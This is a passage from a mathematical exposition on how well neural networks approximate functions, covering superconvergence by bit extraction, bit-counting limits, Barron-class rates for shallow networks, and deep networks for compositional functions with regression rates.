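The limit of DeVore, Howard and Micchelli no longer holds if the weights can change discontinuously as f changes. Yarotsky proved a weaker limit for this case using the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. Applying a threshold to a network's output gives each point one of two labels. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the network can label in every possible way as its weights vary.

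Suppose again that there are K^d bumps, each either present or absent. If a network can approximate every such function to within a third of a bump's height by changing its weights, it can produce every pattern of present and absent bumps at the K^d peaks, so its VC dimension is at least K^d. But the VC dimension of a ReLU network with N weights is at most a constant times N². So K^d is at most about N², and the error is at least a constant times N^(−2r/d).

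This exponent is twice the classical one. In *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks* (2018), Yarotsky showed that networks with a fixed width of 2d + 10 and a depth proportional to N can reach it when r = 1. Yarotsky and Anton Zhevnerchuk extended the result to every r in *The phase diagram of approximation rates for deep neural networks* (2019). The faster rate is often called superconvergence.

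The trick, called bit extraction, is to store many values of f in the digits of a single weight. For r = 1, a first network with about half of the weights interpolates f on a coarse grid of about N points. This grid divides the cube into about N patches, one around each coarse point. A finer grid of N² points has about N points in each patch, and a second network must correct the first at these points.

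It only needs the corrections rounded to multiples of the target error. If one chooses the fine grid to suit that error, the rounded corrections at neighbouring points differ by −1, 0 or 1 steps. Adding 1 turns each difference into a digit 0, 1 or 2, and the digits for a whole patch form one number in base 3. The differences −1, 0, 1, 1, for example, become the digits 0, 1, 2, 2 and then the number

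0/3 + 1/9 + 2/27 + 2/81 = 17/81.

This number is one weight of the network. To extract its base-3 digits, the network repeatedly multiplies by 3 and splits off the whole part. Starting from 17/81, this gives 0 with 17/27 left over, then 1 with 8/9 left over, then 2 with 2/3 left over, and finally 2 with nothing left over. Each step takes a few neurons and uses the remainder from the previous step, so the depth has to grow with the number of digits. Together, N weights hold N² digits, and the error is the same as for a grid with N² points.

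A tiny change in f can push a correction over a rounding threshold, which changes a digit and makes the weight jump. The network must also be very deep. Yarotsky proved that an exponent p between 1/d and 2/d requires a depth of at least about N^(pd−1), up to a logarithmic factor. For example, an exponent of 1.5/d requires about √N layers.

At r = 2 and d = 20, reducing the error tenfold multiplies N by 100,000 instead of ten billion. A classical method would need functions with twice as many derivatives to match this. The gain does not remove the curse of dimensionality, because the required N still grows exponentially with d.

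It is also hard to see how a computer could realise this gain. A ReLU network is continuous, so it has to use a steep ramp to split off the whole part of a number. In Yarotsky's construction, the ramp for a number with t digits has a slope of more than 3^t, so the weights grow exponentially with the depth. A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant binary digits, enough for 33 digits in base 3, but the number of digits the construction stores in each weight grows in proportion to N.

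*Optimal Approximation of Smooth Functions by ReLU Neural Networks* (Nagler, 2026) removes the steep ramps. The technique, which comes from Ou and colleagues, is to write the digits in base 3 but use only 0 and 1. Numbers that begin with 0 then lie between 0 and 1/6, and those that begin with 1 lie between 1/3 and 1/2. A ramp of slope 6 fits in the gap between these ranges, however many digits follow.

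Nagler also reduces the number of digits needed to store smoother functions. For r = 2 and a grid with spacing h, neighbouring values of f differ by about h, but the method needs them to an accuracy of h². Storing each difference separately would therefore take more digits as the grid gets finer. The differences of neighbouring differences, however, are only about h², so each fits into a single digit of fixed size. The network recovers the values by summing twice.

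With these two devices, networks of width W and depth L, with all weights between −1 and 1, reach a uniform error of at most a constant times

(W² L² log W)^(−r/d)

for every r and d. No network of comparable size can do better, even with weights as large as a power of W. The constants grow only as a power of d, unlike the 2^d in Yarotsky's first construction. But even if one sets them to 1, an error of 0.01 at r = 2 and d = 20 takes W²L² of about 10²⁰, or some ten billion layers if the width is fixed.

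### Three numbers for every continuous function

With other activation functions, the parameter count can lose its meaning altogether. Mao and Xu give an example with one input and only three parameters,

θ₁ · cos(θ₂ · cos(⌊θ₃x⌋)),

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For every continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 and every error ε, there are values of θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ that bring this formula within ε of the function.

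The parameter θ₃ cuts the interval into pieces. If θ₃ = 1,000, then ⌊θ₃x⌋ is 0 on the first thousandth of the interval, 1 on the next, and so on up to 999. The inner cosine turns these whole numbers into 1,000 values, cos 0, cos 1, …, cos 999. A combination of these values with whole-number coefficients equals zero only if all the coefficients are zero. As θ₂ increases, the outer cosine's 1,000 arguments grow or shrink at different rates. By a theorem of Kronecker, they eventually come as close as one likes to any chosen set of 1,000 angles, up to multiples of 2π. With θ₁ setting the overall scale, the formula can therefore take nearly the desired value on every piece.

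If each of the 1,000 hands has to point into a window that covers a hundredth of its dial, only about one value of θ₂ in 100^1,000 works, so the wait for all the hands to reach their windows together is long. Writing down such a θ₂ takes about 2,000 decimal digits, two for each piece, which is as many as storing the 1,000 values separately.

The example extends to any number of inputs, because the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem expresses every continuous function of d variables through sums and compositions of functions of one variable. For each d, a fixed number of parameters is therefore enough, however small the error must be. Measured by parameter count alone, there would be no curse of dimensionality. ReLU networks cannot do the same, because their VC dimension is at most a constant times N², but bit extraction uses the same loophole to a smaller degree.

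### Counting bits instead of parameters

Mao and Xu propose to close the loophole by counting every bit used to store the parameters. Suppose a method approximates f with N parameters, and a computer rounds each one to b bits. Rounding shifts each parameter by about 2^(−b) times its largest possible size. The output then shifts by at most this amount times the method's sensitivity, which is the largest factor by which the method can magnify a change in its parameters. To preserve the original error, b has to be about the logarithm of the sensitivity, plus terms that grow like log N and the logarithm of the parameters' size.

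For polynomials, finite elements and shallow networks with bounded weights, the sensitivity grows only as a power of N, so a number of bits proportional to log N is enough for each coefficient. In a deep network, errors multiply from layer to layer. A neuron that sums W inputs with weights of size up to B can enlarge an error in its inputs by a factor of W · B. Mao and Xu bound the sensitivity over L layers by roughly ((W + 1)B)^L, so the bits per weight grow in proportion to L · log((W + 1)B).

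The very deep network that Mao and Xu examine has a fixed width, a depth proportional to N and weights as large as 2^(cN). The logarithm of B is then proportional to N, and each weight needs about N² bits. The whole network takes about N³ bits to reach an error of N^(−2r/d). In terms of the total number of bits m, the error is m^(−2r/(3d)), which shrinks more slowly than the error of polynomials. Mao and Xu note that this is only an upper bound on the error and that a more careful construction might improve it.

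Nagler's construction uses weights of at most 1, so by the same sensitivity bound it needs only about N bits per weight, or N² bits in total, and the error becomes m^(−r/d).

| Method | Error in N | Bits per parameter | Error in total bits m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomials | N^(−r/d) | log N | (m/log m)^(−r/d) |
| Very deep network, exponentially large weights (Mao and Xu) | N^(−2r/d) | N² | m^(−2r/(3d)) |
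| Very deep network, bounded weights (Nagler) | N^(−2r/d) | N | m^(−r/d) |
| Best possible (Birman and Solomyak) | – | – | m^(−r/d) |

The entries are orders of magnitude, without constants. By this measure, very deep networks save a logarithm compared with polynomials and nothing more.

The argument also works in reverse, and then it applies to any construction. The metric entropy of the smooth class implies that a method needs at least a constant times N² bits to reach an error of N^(−2r/d). If the method has N weights, each must hold at least a constant times N bits on average. Superconvergence therefore requires a precision that grows at least in proportion to the size of the network.

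An ordinary computer stores weights at a fixed precision. With 64 bits per weight, a network of N weights holds 64N bits, so its worst error on the smooth class is at least a constant times (64N)^(−r/d). This bound has the classical exponent but holds even if the weights do not depend continuously on f. Extra bits per weight help little in high dimension. At r = 2 and d = 20, going from 1 bit per weight to 64 lowers the bound by only a third.

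A network can also store information in its wiring if each function gets its own architecture. Yarotsky tried this in the 2016 paper for r = 1 and one input. The network contains a set of small shapes, and its connections determine which shape corrects which interval. It needs about 1/(ε ln(1/ε)) weights, whereas every method whose parameters depend continuously on the function needs at least a constant times 1/ε. This saves only a logarithmic factor, which is consistent with the bit count, because a connection that can lead to any of N neurons carries log₂ N bits.

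### What the bit count leaves open

For functions with r bounded derivatives, no method that stores its parameters with a fixed number of bits can have an exponent better than r/d. A faster rate in high dimension therefore requires stronger assumptions about the function.

Mao and Xu argue that fast rates in high dimension always come from the class of functions, not the method. Their classical example is the sparse grid, which keeps only the most useful points of a full grid. Its root-mean-square error falls like N^(−2) for any number d of inputs, apart from logarithms, if the function has bounded mixed derivatives up to second order in every variable at once. This condition is severe because it involves derivatives of total order up to 2d. Mao and Xu show that the metric entropy of this class falls at essentially the same rate as that of functions with 2d ordinary derivatives, for which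 plain polynomials also have an error of N^(−2). They also attribute the dimension-independent rates of shallow networks to the low metric entropy of the functions concerned.

The choice of method also matters. Metric entropy gives the error of the best method for a class but does not identify which methods come near it. On functions with bounded mixed derivatives, a full grid with N points has an error of N^(−2/d), even if the function varies in only one direction, because the grid has only N^(1/d) different positions along that direction. A sparse grid makes far better use of the same assumption. A network could likewise be a good or a bad choice for a class whose entropy is small.

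A network built for one particular function may be far smaller than the worst case over the smooth class requires, but Yarotsky shows that the curse of dimensionality can persist even then. For every r and d, there is a single function with r bounded derivatives for which the number of neurons cannot grow more slowly than ε^(−d/(9r)), even if one designs the architecture for that function alone. This exponent is one ninth of the classical one, or about 1.1 instead of 10 at r = 2 and d = 20, so the theorem still allows particular functions to need far fewer neurons than the worst case.

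Finally, the number of bits measures storage and leaves out the work of finding what to store. The best m-bit description in Mao and Xu's theorem comes from an encoder that knows f completely and can compare all 2^m strings. The three-parameter formula shows that a short description can still be hard to find. It has only three numbers, but θ₂ lies somewhere in a range of 100^1,000 and must set every clock correctly to within a small fraction of a turn. A value just outside the right interval gives no information about which direction to move.

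Nagler's regression result has the same gap. A ReLU network of suitable size, fitted to n noisy samples, has an expected mean-square error of at most a constant times n^(−2r/(2r+d)), which is Stone's optimal rate with no extra logarithmic factors. The theorem assumes that training brings the loss to within n^(−2r/(2r+d)) of the lowest value possible for a network of that size, but gives no procedure for doing so.

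## Barron functions and the dimension-independent rate for shallow networks

Since no method can approximate all smooth functions quickly in high dimensions, a faster rate requires a smaller class of functions. *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (Barron, 1993) introduced the best-known such class. Networks with one hidden layer approximate the functions in this class with a root-mean-square error that falls like one over the square root of the number of neurons, for any number of inputs.

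### Two definitions of a Barron function

Barron's definition uses the Fourier transform, which writes a function as a sum of waves:

f(x) = ∫ e^(iω·x) f̂(ω) dω.

The vector ω gives the direction of a wave, its length |ω| gives how fast the wave oscillates, and |f̂(ω)| gives its strength. Barron's condition is that

C_f = ∫ |ω| |f̂(ω)| dω

is finite. This number adds up the strengths of all the waves and gives fast waves more weight. If it is finite, f has a continuous gradient. On a bounded domain, f only needs to agree with some function that satisfies the condition on the whole space.

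The theorem concerns shallow networks with a sigmoidal activation, meaning a bounded function that tends to 0 on the far left and to 1 on the far right. If the inputs lie in a ball of radius r, then for every width W there is a network with W neurons and

mean-square error ≤ (2rC_f)²/W.

The average can be over any probability distribution on the ball. Each neuron has d + 2 parameters, so N = (d + 2)W + 1.

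Later work usually defines Barron functions through neurons instead. *Curse of Dimensionality in Neural Network Optimization* (Na and Yang, 2026) defines a Barron function as an average of neurons a · σ(w·x + b) over a probability distribution of a, w and b. For ReLU neurons, its Barron norm is the smallest possible average of |a| · (|w₁| + … + |w_d| + |b|). *Sharp Bounds on the Approximation Rates, Metric Entropy, and n-widths* (Siegel and Xu, 2021) fixes the length of w at 1 and defines the norm as the smallest total output weight with which neurons can represent the function, exactly or in the limit. For ReLU, both definitions give the same class of functions.

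Every function that satisfies Barron's Fourier condition is an average of sigmoidal neurons with finite total weight. For ReLU neurons, it is enough that the integral is finite with |ω|² in place of |ω| and an added term for low frequencies. The converse fails for a single ReLU neuron, which has a small norm by the later definition but an infinite C_f because its gradient jumps at the kink.

The two definitions can also differ when both norms are finite. A single threshold neuron can compute the majority function, which takes d inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 if at least half are 1. But Siu and Bruck proved that the total strength of the function's waves grows faster than any power of d.

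### The proof by random sampling

The rate follows from a short argument that Barron credits to Maurey. Suppose f is a weighted sum of neurons hᵢ whose values lie between −1 and 1, with weights aᵢ whose absolute values add up to B. Draw a neuron at random, choosing hᵢ with probability |aᵢ|/B, and multiply it by B and by the sign of aᵢ. The expected value of the result is f. Now draw W neurons independently in this way and average the results.

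At any fixed input x, each draw gives a random number between −B and B with mean f(x), so its variance is at most B². The variance of an average of W independent draws is W times smaller, or at most B²/W. Averaging over all inputs, the expected mean-square error is also at most B²/W. At least one set of draws must do no worse than the expected value, so there is a network with W neurons and

root-mean-square error ≤ B/√W.

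The argument does not use the number of inputs, much as the margin of error of an opinion poll depends on how many people the pollster asks and hardly at all on the size of the country.

For B = 10 and an error of 0.01, √W is 1,000, so a million neurons are enough for any d. With 20 inputs, that makes 22 million parameters, while a grid with ten intervals per axis would need 6.7 × 10²⁰. Barron also extends the theorem to infinitely many inputs. In one example, the input is an entire signal x(t) and the mean-square error is at most 4/W.

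The rate is modest, since reducing the error tenfold requires a hundred times as many neurons. With two inputs and r = 2, a grid achieves the same reduction with only ten times as many numbers.

To apply the argument to the Fourier condition, Barron approximates cosine waves with neurons. The function f − f(0) is an average of cosine waves, each with a slope of at most rC_f when measured along its own direction on a scale from −1 to 1. A step function with many small steps can approximate each wave closely, and the heights of its steps add up to at most 2rC_f. Each step is a threshold neuron, which a steep sigmoid can approximate. This gives B = 2rC_f, as in the theorem.

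Steeper neurons need larger inner weights, so these weights must grow with the network. For the logistic sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−t)), Barron shows that inner weights of about √W · ln W preserve the rate. ReLU neurons don't need this growth, because one can always scale down a neuron's inner weights and scale up its output weight to compensate.

Like other approximation proofs, this one requires complete knowledge of f. Barron showed, using a lemma by Lee Jones, that adding neurons one at a time, with the earlier ones fixed, still gives the same rate. But each new neuron has to be nearly the best possible, and the optimization problem for finding it can have many local minima. Barron knew of no algorithm that provably learns these functions in time polynomial in d.

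### Sharper rates, and the limit for fixed bases

Independent draws are somewhat wasteful, because some of the neurons will be nearly identical. Makovoz improved the rate by sorting the neurons into about W groups of similar ones and sampling from every group. A threshold neuron is described by a direction and an offset, which take d numbers in total, so each group has a diameter of about W^(−1/d). Two threshold neurons whose edges are a distance δ apart disagree only on a strip of width about δ, so their root-mean-square difference is about √δ. The small variation within each group therefore reduces the error by a further factor of W^(−1/(2d)), which gives an exponent of 1/2 + 1/(2d). *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) gives the exponent as (d + 1)/d, which is the same rate in mean-square error.

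Siegel and Xu found the best possible rate for the activation functions max(t, 0)^k, where k = 1 is ReLU and k = 0 is the threshold. For larger k, the neurons vary more smoothly with direction and offset. Within a group, polynomial interpolation between a few neurons reproduces the others up to a difference of about the diameter to the power k + 1/2, and only this difference has to be sampled. The resulting bound is

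error ≤ C · W^(−1/2 − (2k+1)/(2d)).

Siegel and Xu also used metric entropy to prove that no larger exponent is possible as long as the output weights stay bounded. The gain over 1/2 approaches zero as d grows. *Sharp uniform approximation for spectral Barron functions by deep neural networks* (2025) notes this limit for Makovoz's version. The constant C can be large.

This rate requires adapting the neurons to the function. Barron proved that any N functions fixed in advance, such as polynomials or splines, leave an error of at least a constant times (C/d) · N^(−1/d) on some function with C_f ≤ C. The proof takes 2N waves that are orthogonal to one another and have a root-mean-square size of 1. The linear combinations of the N fixed functions form a space of at most N dimensions, so the squared sizes of the waves' projections onto it add up to at most N. At least one wave therefore has a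 projection with squared size at most 1/2, which puts that wave at a distance of at least √(1/2), or about 0.71, from every combination of the fixed functions.

In d dimensions, there are 2N such waves with frequencies up to roughly N^(1/d). The condition C_f ≤ C allows a wave of this frequency an amplitude of about C/N^(1/d), which gives the bound, apart from its dependence on d. A network avoids this problem because its neurons' weight vectors can point in the direction of whichever wave it has to approximate.

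For the class built from neurons max(t, 0)^k, Siegel and Xu showed that the best fixed basis has exponent (2k+1)/(2d). This is 1/2 less than the network's exponent in every dimension. The table compares the two exponents for ReLU.

| Inputs d | Network exponent | Growth in W for a tenfold smaller error | Fixed-basis exponent | Growth in N for a tenfold smaller error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 | 6.3 | 0.75 | 22 |
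| 8 | 0.69 | 28 | 0.19 | 220,000 |
| 20 | 0.575 | 55 | 0.075 | 2.2 × 10¹³ |

Other adaptive methods also have this advantage over fixed bases. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) credits Emmanuel Candès with the observation that sums of waves also reach the rate of 1/2 on Barron's Fourier class if one chooses the frequencies to suit the function.

### How the norm grows with dimension

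The exponent does not depend on d, but the norm C_f can. It grows only mildly for the Gaussian bump exp(−|x|²/2), whose Fourier transform is a Gaussian probability density. C_f is then the average length of a standard Gaussian vector, which is at most √d.

Barron gives a more convenient form of the bound for a cube of side s. It is s · C′/√W, where C′ is the same integral as C_f with |ω₁| + … + |ω_d| in place of |ω|. For the Gaussian bump, C′ is about 0.8d, so on the unit cube with 20 inputs the bound falls to 0.01 at about 2.5 million neurons.

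A ridge function varies in only one direction and has the form g(a·x), where a has length 1. Its C_f equals that of the one-variable function g, regardless of the number of inputs.

For radial functions, which depend only on the distance from a point, C_f typically grows exponentially with the dimension d, because its integral in polar coordinates contains the frequency to the power d. The Gaussian is an exception. Barron suggests giving the network the squares x₁², …, x_d² as extra inputs. A radial function is then a ridge function, meaning a function of a single weighted sum of the inputs, and its norm is a one-dimensional integral.

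Barron (1994) notes in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks* that many products of the form g₁(x₁) · … · g_d(x_d) also have an exponentially large C_f. Even when the constant is small, it can grow exponentially relative to the size of the function. For example, the product cos(2πx₁) · … · cos(2πx_d) has C′ = 2πd, which is about 126 for 20 inputs. Its root-mean-square size on the unit cube is 2^(−d/2), or about 0.001, so a network that always returns zero has an error of about 0.001. The bound guarantees an error of a tenth of that size only with 1.7 trillion neurons, and this number more than doubles with each additional input. A deep network could instead compute the cosines separately and multiply them with Yarotsky's multiplication networks.

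Even when the norm is small, the theorem does not guarantee high accuracy with a network of reasonable size. Adcock and Dexter's networks reached at most three digits of accuracy on exp(−(cos x₁ + … + cos x₈)/64). For this function, C′ is only about 0.14, and on their cube of side 2 the bound is 0.28/√W. The bound guarantees an error of 0.001 with 79,000 neurons, but it takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ neurons to guarantee 10⁻⁸, which is close to what the polynomials achieved. Far smaller networks can do better because the function is so smooth, but Barron's theorem does not use the extra smoothness.

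### Barron functions and derivatives

Any function that is smooth enough in the ordinary sense is a Barron function. More smoothness is needed in higher dimensions, because there are more waves at high frequencies and their strengths must fall off faster for C_f to be finite. Barron showed that continuous derivatives up to order ⌊d/2⌋ + 2 are enough, which Na and Yang state as more than d/2 + 1 derivatives.

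Na and Yang also proved that for every whole number r below d/2, some function with r continuous derivatives is not a Barron function. With 20 inputs, 12 continuous derivatives guarantee that a function is Barron and nine do not, but the theorems do not settle whether 10 or 11 do.

Barron functions can still approximate such a function, but their norms must grow quickly as the error shrinks. Na and Yang show that for some functions with r derivatives, the error of the best Barron function with norm at most κ cannot fall faster than κ^(−2r/(d−2r)). For r = 2 and d = 20, this bound is κ^(−1/4), so a tenfold smaller error requires a norm 10,000 times as large. Gradient training is also slow on these functions.

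If an approximation at this rate is available, we can combine it with random sampling, which uses about (norm/error)² neurons. When the error shrinks by a factor of 10, the norm grows by a factor of 10,000, so the number of neurons grows by a factor of (10,000 × 10)², or ten billion, exactly as in the grid method. In general, the calculation gives ε^(−d/r) neurons for an error of ε, so approximating general smooth functions by Barron functions brings back the classical rate.

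The dimension-independent rate looks less surprising because Barron's condition is, as Petersen and Zech describe it, in effect a smoothness assumption that gets stricter as d increases. They point out that splines also achieve an approximation rate of 1/2 for functions with d/2 + 2 square-integrable derivatives.

Mao and Xu make the comparison exact using the Sobolev class of functions with (d + 2k + 1)/2 derivatives bounded in the mean-square sense, which is 11.5 derivatives for k = 1 and d = 20. (The Fourier transform lets us define half a derivative.) The metric entropy of this class falls with the exponent 1/2 + (2k+1)/(2d), the same as for the class built from neurons max(t, 0)^k. Describing a function to a given accuracy therefore takes about the same number of bits in either class.

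Networks can reach this rate on the Sobolev class without training the inner weights. One spreads the neurons' directions and offsets evenly, keeps them fixed, and fits only the output weights, which is a linear problem with no bad local minima. The error is at most a constant times W^(−1/2 − (2k+1)/(2d)), the same rate as for fully adaptive networks on the Barron class. This supports Mao and Xu's view that fast rates come from the class of functions rather than the method.

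For d = 20, the Barron class for ReLU has the same entropy as a class of functions with 11.5 derivatives, but the two classes contain very different functions. The Barron class includes functions with a single kink in any direction, which are far from having 11.5 derivatives but which one ReLU neuron reproduces exactly. If the inner weights are fixed, the network is a linear fit in a fixed basis, and its exponent on the Barron class is at most 0.075, compared with 0.575 when the inner weights are adaptive. Training the inner weights can therefore greatly improve the rate for a function that changes sharply along a few unknown directions. For a function that is very smooth in every direction, a linear fit can have the same exponent as a trained network.

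### How many samples are needed

A large network is only useful if there is enough data to fit it. Barron proved in 1994 that a shallow network fitted to n samples has an expected mean-square error of at most a constant times

C_f²/W + (W · d/n) · log n.

The first term is the approximation error and the second is the sampling error. They are equal when W is about C_f · √(n/(d log n)), and the bound is then a constant times C_f · √((d/n) log n). Ignoring the logarithm, halving the mean-square error takes four times as much data for any d, compared with 64 times as much for general functions with r = 2 and d = 20.

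The required number of samples can still be very large. If C_f and the constants are 1, a root-mean-square error of 0.01 with 20 inputs requires a network with 10,000 neurons and about 50 billion samples. The bound covers samples with no noise or bounded noise. It assumes that training finds the best network of the chosen size, with a penalty for complexity.

For noisy samples, this rate is close to the best possible, by a metric-entropy argument. Suppose m bits are enough to describe any function in a class to within a root-mean-square error of m^(−a). Determining m bits from n noisy samples adds a squared error of about m/n. Setting this equal to the squared description error, m^(−2a), gives a mean-square error of about n^(−2a/(2a+1)), which is the optimal rate for such classes. With a = r/d, this is Stone's rate for smooth functions.

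For Barron's Fourier class, Mao and Xu give a = 1/2 + 1/d, up to logarithmic factors. This makes the optimal exponent (d + 2)/(2d + 2), or 0.524 for 20 inputs, so the exponent of 1/2 in Barron's bound can be improved only slightly.

### Choosing where to put the neurons

Randomly sampled neurons give the rate of 1/2 only if their distribution is suitable. Welper (2026), in *Barron Approximation and locally optimal weight densities for shallow neural networks*, studies other distributions. If a distribution rarely produces a neuron that is important for approximating f, that neuron must have a large output weight when it appears. The mean-square error is at most 2/W times the average squared contribution of a neuron, where the contribution is the size of its output weight times the size of the neuron. This average is smallest when all neurons contribute equally, in which case it equals the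 square of the Barron norm.

With one input, the best distribution places neurons densely where |f″| is large, because a neuron ReLU(x − w) puts a kink at w and f″(w) measures how sharply f bends there.

The second derivative of f(x) = |x − 1/2|^1.25 grows like |x − 1/2|^(−0.75) near x = 1/2. Its absolute value has a finite integral, so the Barron norm is finite and the best distribution of kinks gives the rate of 1/2. If the kinks are spread uniformly instead, the bound contains the integral of the squared second derivative, which grows like |x − 1/2|^(−1.5). That integral is infinite, so the theorem gives no rate. In high dimension, a good distribution must also favour the directions in which f varies.

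Ordinary training theory does not distinguish distributions of neurons that give accurate finite networks from those that give poor ones. The mean-field approach treats an infinitely wide network as a distribution of neurons and minimises its error, but any distribution that covers all the neurons f needs can bring this error to zero. Welper instead minimises the expected error of a network with W neurons drawn from the distribution.

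This new loss is convex in the distribution when the output weights are ideal, so every local minimum is a global one. At a minimum of the loss, all neurons contribute equally and the sampled networks reach Barron's rate. Because the ideal weights depend on the unknown function, a more practical version computes the output weights by fitting finite networks, which adds error terms. The corresponding training method resembles dropout, which switches off a random selection of neurons at each step. These guarantees apply to networks sampled from a minimum of the loss and do not bound the number of training steps needed to reach one.

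## Functions composed of low-dimensional pieces

Barron's theorem gives weak guarantees for products and for most radial functions, although both have a simple structure. A product of eight numbers takes only seven multiplications of two numbers each. A compositional function is built by nesting functions that each take only a few inputs. If these pieces are smooth, deep networks can approximate the whole function at a rate that depends on the number of inputs to each piece rather than on d.

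### A tree of two-input functions

The main example of Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep*, has eight inputs:

f(x₁, …, x₈) = h₇(h₅(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)), h₆(h₃(x₅, x₆), h₄(x₇, x₈))).

The seven pieces form a binary tree with three levels. With d inputs, such a tree has d − 1 pieces.

A deep network can copy the tree by using a small shallow network for each piece. The outputs of the networks for h₁ and h₂ are the inputs of the network for h₅, and so on up to h₇. Each small network only has to approximate a function of two inputs. If the function has r bounded derivatives and the activation is smooth and not a polynomial, about ε^(−2/r) neurons are enough for a uniform error of ε, which is the grid rate for two inputs. The whole network therefore needs at most a constant times

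(d − 1) · ε^(−2/r)

neurons, compared with ε^(−d/r) for general smooth functions. With r = 2, d = 8, an error of 0.01 and constants of 1, that is 700 neurons instead of 100 million.

The theorem also covers other arrangements of pieces, as long as no piece feeds back into itself. If piece v has d_v inputs and r_v bounded derivatives, the number of neurons needed is at most a constant times the sum of ε^(−d_v/r_v) over all pieces. For small ε, the term for the piece with the largest ratio d_v/r_v dominates the sum. When all pieces are equally smooth, this is the piece with the most inputs, so its number of inputs replaces d in the exponent.

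A piece with many inputs does no harm if it is smooth enough. For example, a network can add d numbers exactly. Splitting a function into pieces can also help when d is small. The function |x² − y²| has kinks, so it has r = 1, and approximating it as a general function of two inputs takes about ε^(−2) neurons. Splitting it into a polynomial followed by an absolute value reduces this to about ε^(−1), because the piece with the kink has only one input.

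The network's wiring has to contain the tree, but it doesn't have to match it exactly. Convolutional networks have this kind of local wiring, since each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the previous layer. They usually apply the same weights to every patch. In an image-recognition test by Poggio and colleagues, a convolutional network without weight sharing still clearly outperformed fully connected ones, which suggests that local wiring matters more than weight sharing.

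The ε^(−d/r) figure for shallow networks applies to smooth functions in general, so it does not prove that shallow networks approximate compositional functions badly. However, there are proofs that shallow networks do badly on particular compositional functions. *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025) cites a theorem by Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir about certain radial functions. A network with two hidden layers can represent them with a number of neurons that grows as a power of d, while a network with one hidden layer needs exponentially many. Radial functions are compositional because they can be computed by squaring each input, adding the squares and applying a function of one variable to the sum.

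### How errors pass through the nesting

Suppose networks P, P₁ and P₂ approximate the pieces h, h₁ and h₂, each with a uniform error of at most ε. The error of the nested network splits into two parts:

h(h₁, h₂) − P(P₁, P₂) = [h(h₁, h₂) − h(P₁, P₂)] + [h(P₁, P₂) − P(P₁, P₂)].

The second bracket is at most ε because P is within ε of h everywhere. The first bracket is the effect of giving h slightly wrong inputs. It is at most Kε, where K is the Lipschitz constant of h, the largest factor by which h can magnify a change in its inputs. The total error is therefore at most (K + 1)ε.

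The argument requires a uniform error bound for every piece, because the inner pieces may send most inputs to a small region. An approximation of h that is accurate on average could be poor there.

With L levels, the error is at most ε · (1 + K + … + K^(L−1)). When the pieces multiply numbers between −1 and 1, K is 2, so a product of eight numbers has an error of at most 7ε. For a full tree with d inputs, the bound is (d − 1)ε. To keep the total error below ε, each piece must be accurate to within ε/(d − 1). At r = 2, this takes about (d − 1)²/ε neurons in total, which grows only quadratically with d.

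Steeper pieces magnify the error much more. If K = 10, three levels multiply it by up to 111 and ten levels by up to about a billion. The exponent of ε stays the same, but the constant becomes so large that the bound is useless.

### Rates from noisy samples

Bauer and Kohler (2019), in *On Deep Learning as a Remedy for the Curse of Dimensionality*, proved a corresponding theorem for regression. They had in mind technical systems made of modules, each of which processes a few quantities and passes on the result. In their model, every piece takes at most d* inputs, and the inputs of the lowest pieces can be weighted sums of x₁, …, x_d. If the pieces have r bounded derivatives, a suitable network fitted to n noisy samples by least squares has an expected mean-square error of at most a constant times

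(log n)³ · n^(−2r/(2r+d*)).

Apart from the logarithmic factor, this is Stone's optimal rate with d* in place of d. An earlier theorem by Kohler and Adam Krzyżak covered only r ≤ 1, so for d* = 5 its rate was no better than n^(−2/7).

Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric Regression Using Deep Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Function*, proved a similar theorem for ReLU networks and allowed the smoothness to differ between levels. Let level 0 contain the innermost pieces and level q the outermost, and let the pieces at level i have tᵢ inputs and smoothness rᵢ. The smoothness can be a fraction. The square root, for example, has smoothness 1/2 at zero, because a change of δ in its input can change its output by √δ. The effective smoothness of level i is

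rᵢ* = rᵢ · min(rᵢ₊₁, 1) · … · min(r_q, 1),

and the mean-square error is, up to logarithms, at most a constant times the largest of the terms

n^(−2rᵢ*/(2rᵢ* + tᵢ)).

The factors min(r, 1) account for how later pieces change an error. A later piece with smoothness 1 or more multiplies a small error by at most a constant, which leaves the exponent unchanged. A square root can turn an error of δ into √δ, so it halves the effective smoothness of every earlier piece. If a two-input piece with r = 2 feeds into a square root, its effective smoothness is 1 and the exponent drops from 2/3 to 1/2.

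Schmidt-Hieber also proved that no method can have a better exponent on the whole class, as long as no piece takes more inputs than any earlier level takes in total.

In the binary tree with r = 2, every piece has two inputs and an effective smoothness of 2, so the mean-square error falls like n^(−4/6) = n^(−2/3), compared with n^(−1/3) for general functions of eight variables.

| Class of functions, r = 2 | Exponent in n | Data needed for a tenth of the mean-square error |
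|---|---|---|
| All smooth functions, d = 8 | 1/3 | 1,000 times |
| All smooth functions, d = 20 | 1/6 | 1,000,000 times |
| Binary tree, any d | 2/3 | 32 times |
| Sum of one-input functions, any d | 4/5 | 18 times |

Low-dimensional structure only helps a method that can use it. Schmidt-Hieber compares networks with wavelet series, which are weighted sums of localised waves fixed in advance, on functions of the form h(x₁ + … + x_d). Wavelet series cannot converge faster than n^(−2r/(2r+d)), while a well-fitted network converges at the rate n^(−2r/(2r+1)), up to logarithmic factors. With r = 2 and 20 inputs, these rates are n^(−1/6) for wavelet series and n^(−4/5) for the network.

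### What the regression theorems assume

Schmidt-Hieber's theorem requires a sparse network, in which most weights are exactly zero, and ordinary training does not produce such networks. For the binary tree and a million samples, the theorem requires about 180 hidden layers of at least 100 neurons each, with the unspecified constants set to 1. Such a network has about 1.8 million weights, and all but about 1,400 must be zero.

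Bauer and Kohler limit the number of weights by wiring the network to match the assumed structure. For the binary tree, their network has seven subnetworks, one for each piece, and each has two hidden layers. In practice the user doesn't know the number of levels or d* and has to choose them by testing candidates on held-out data.

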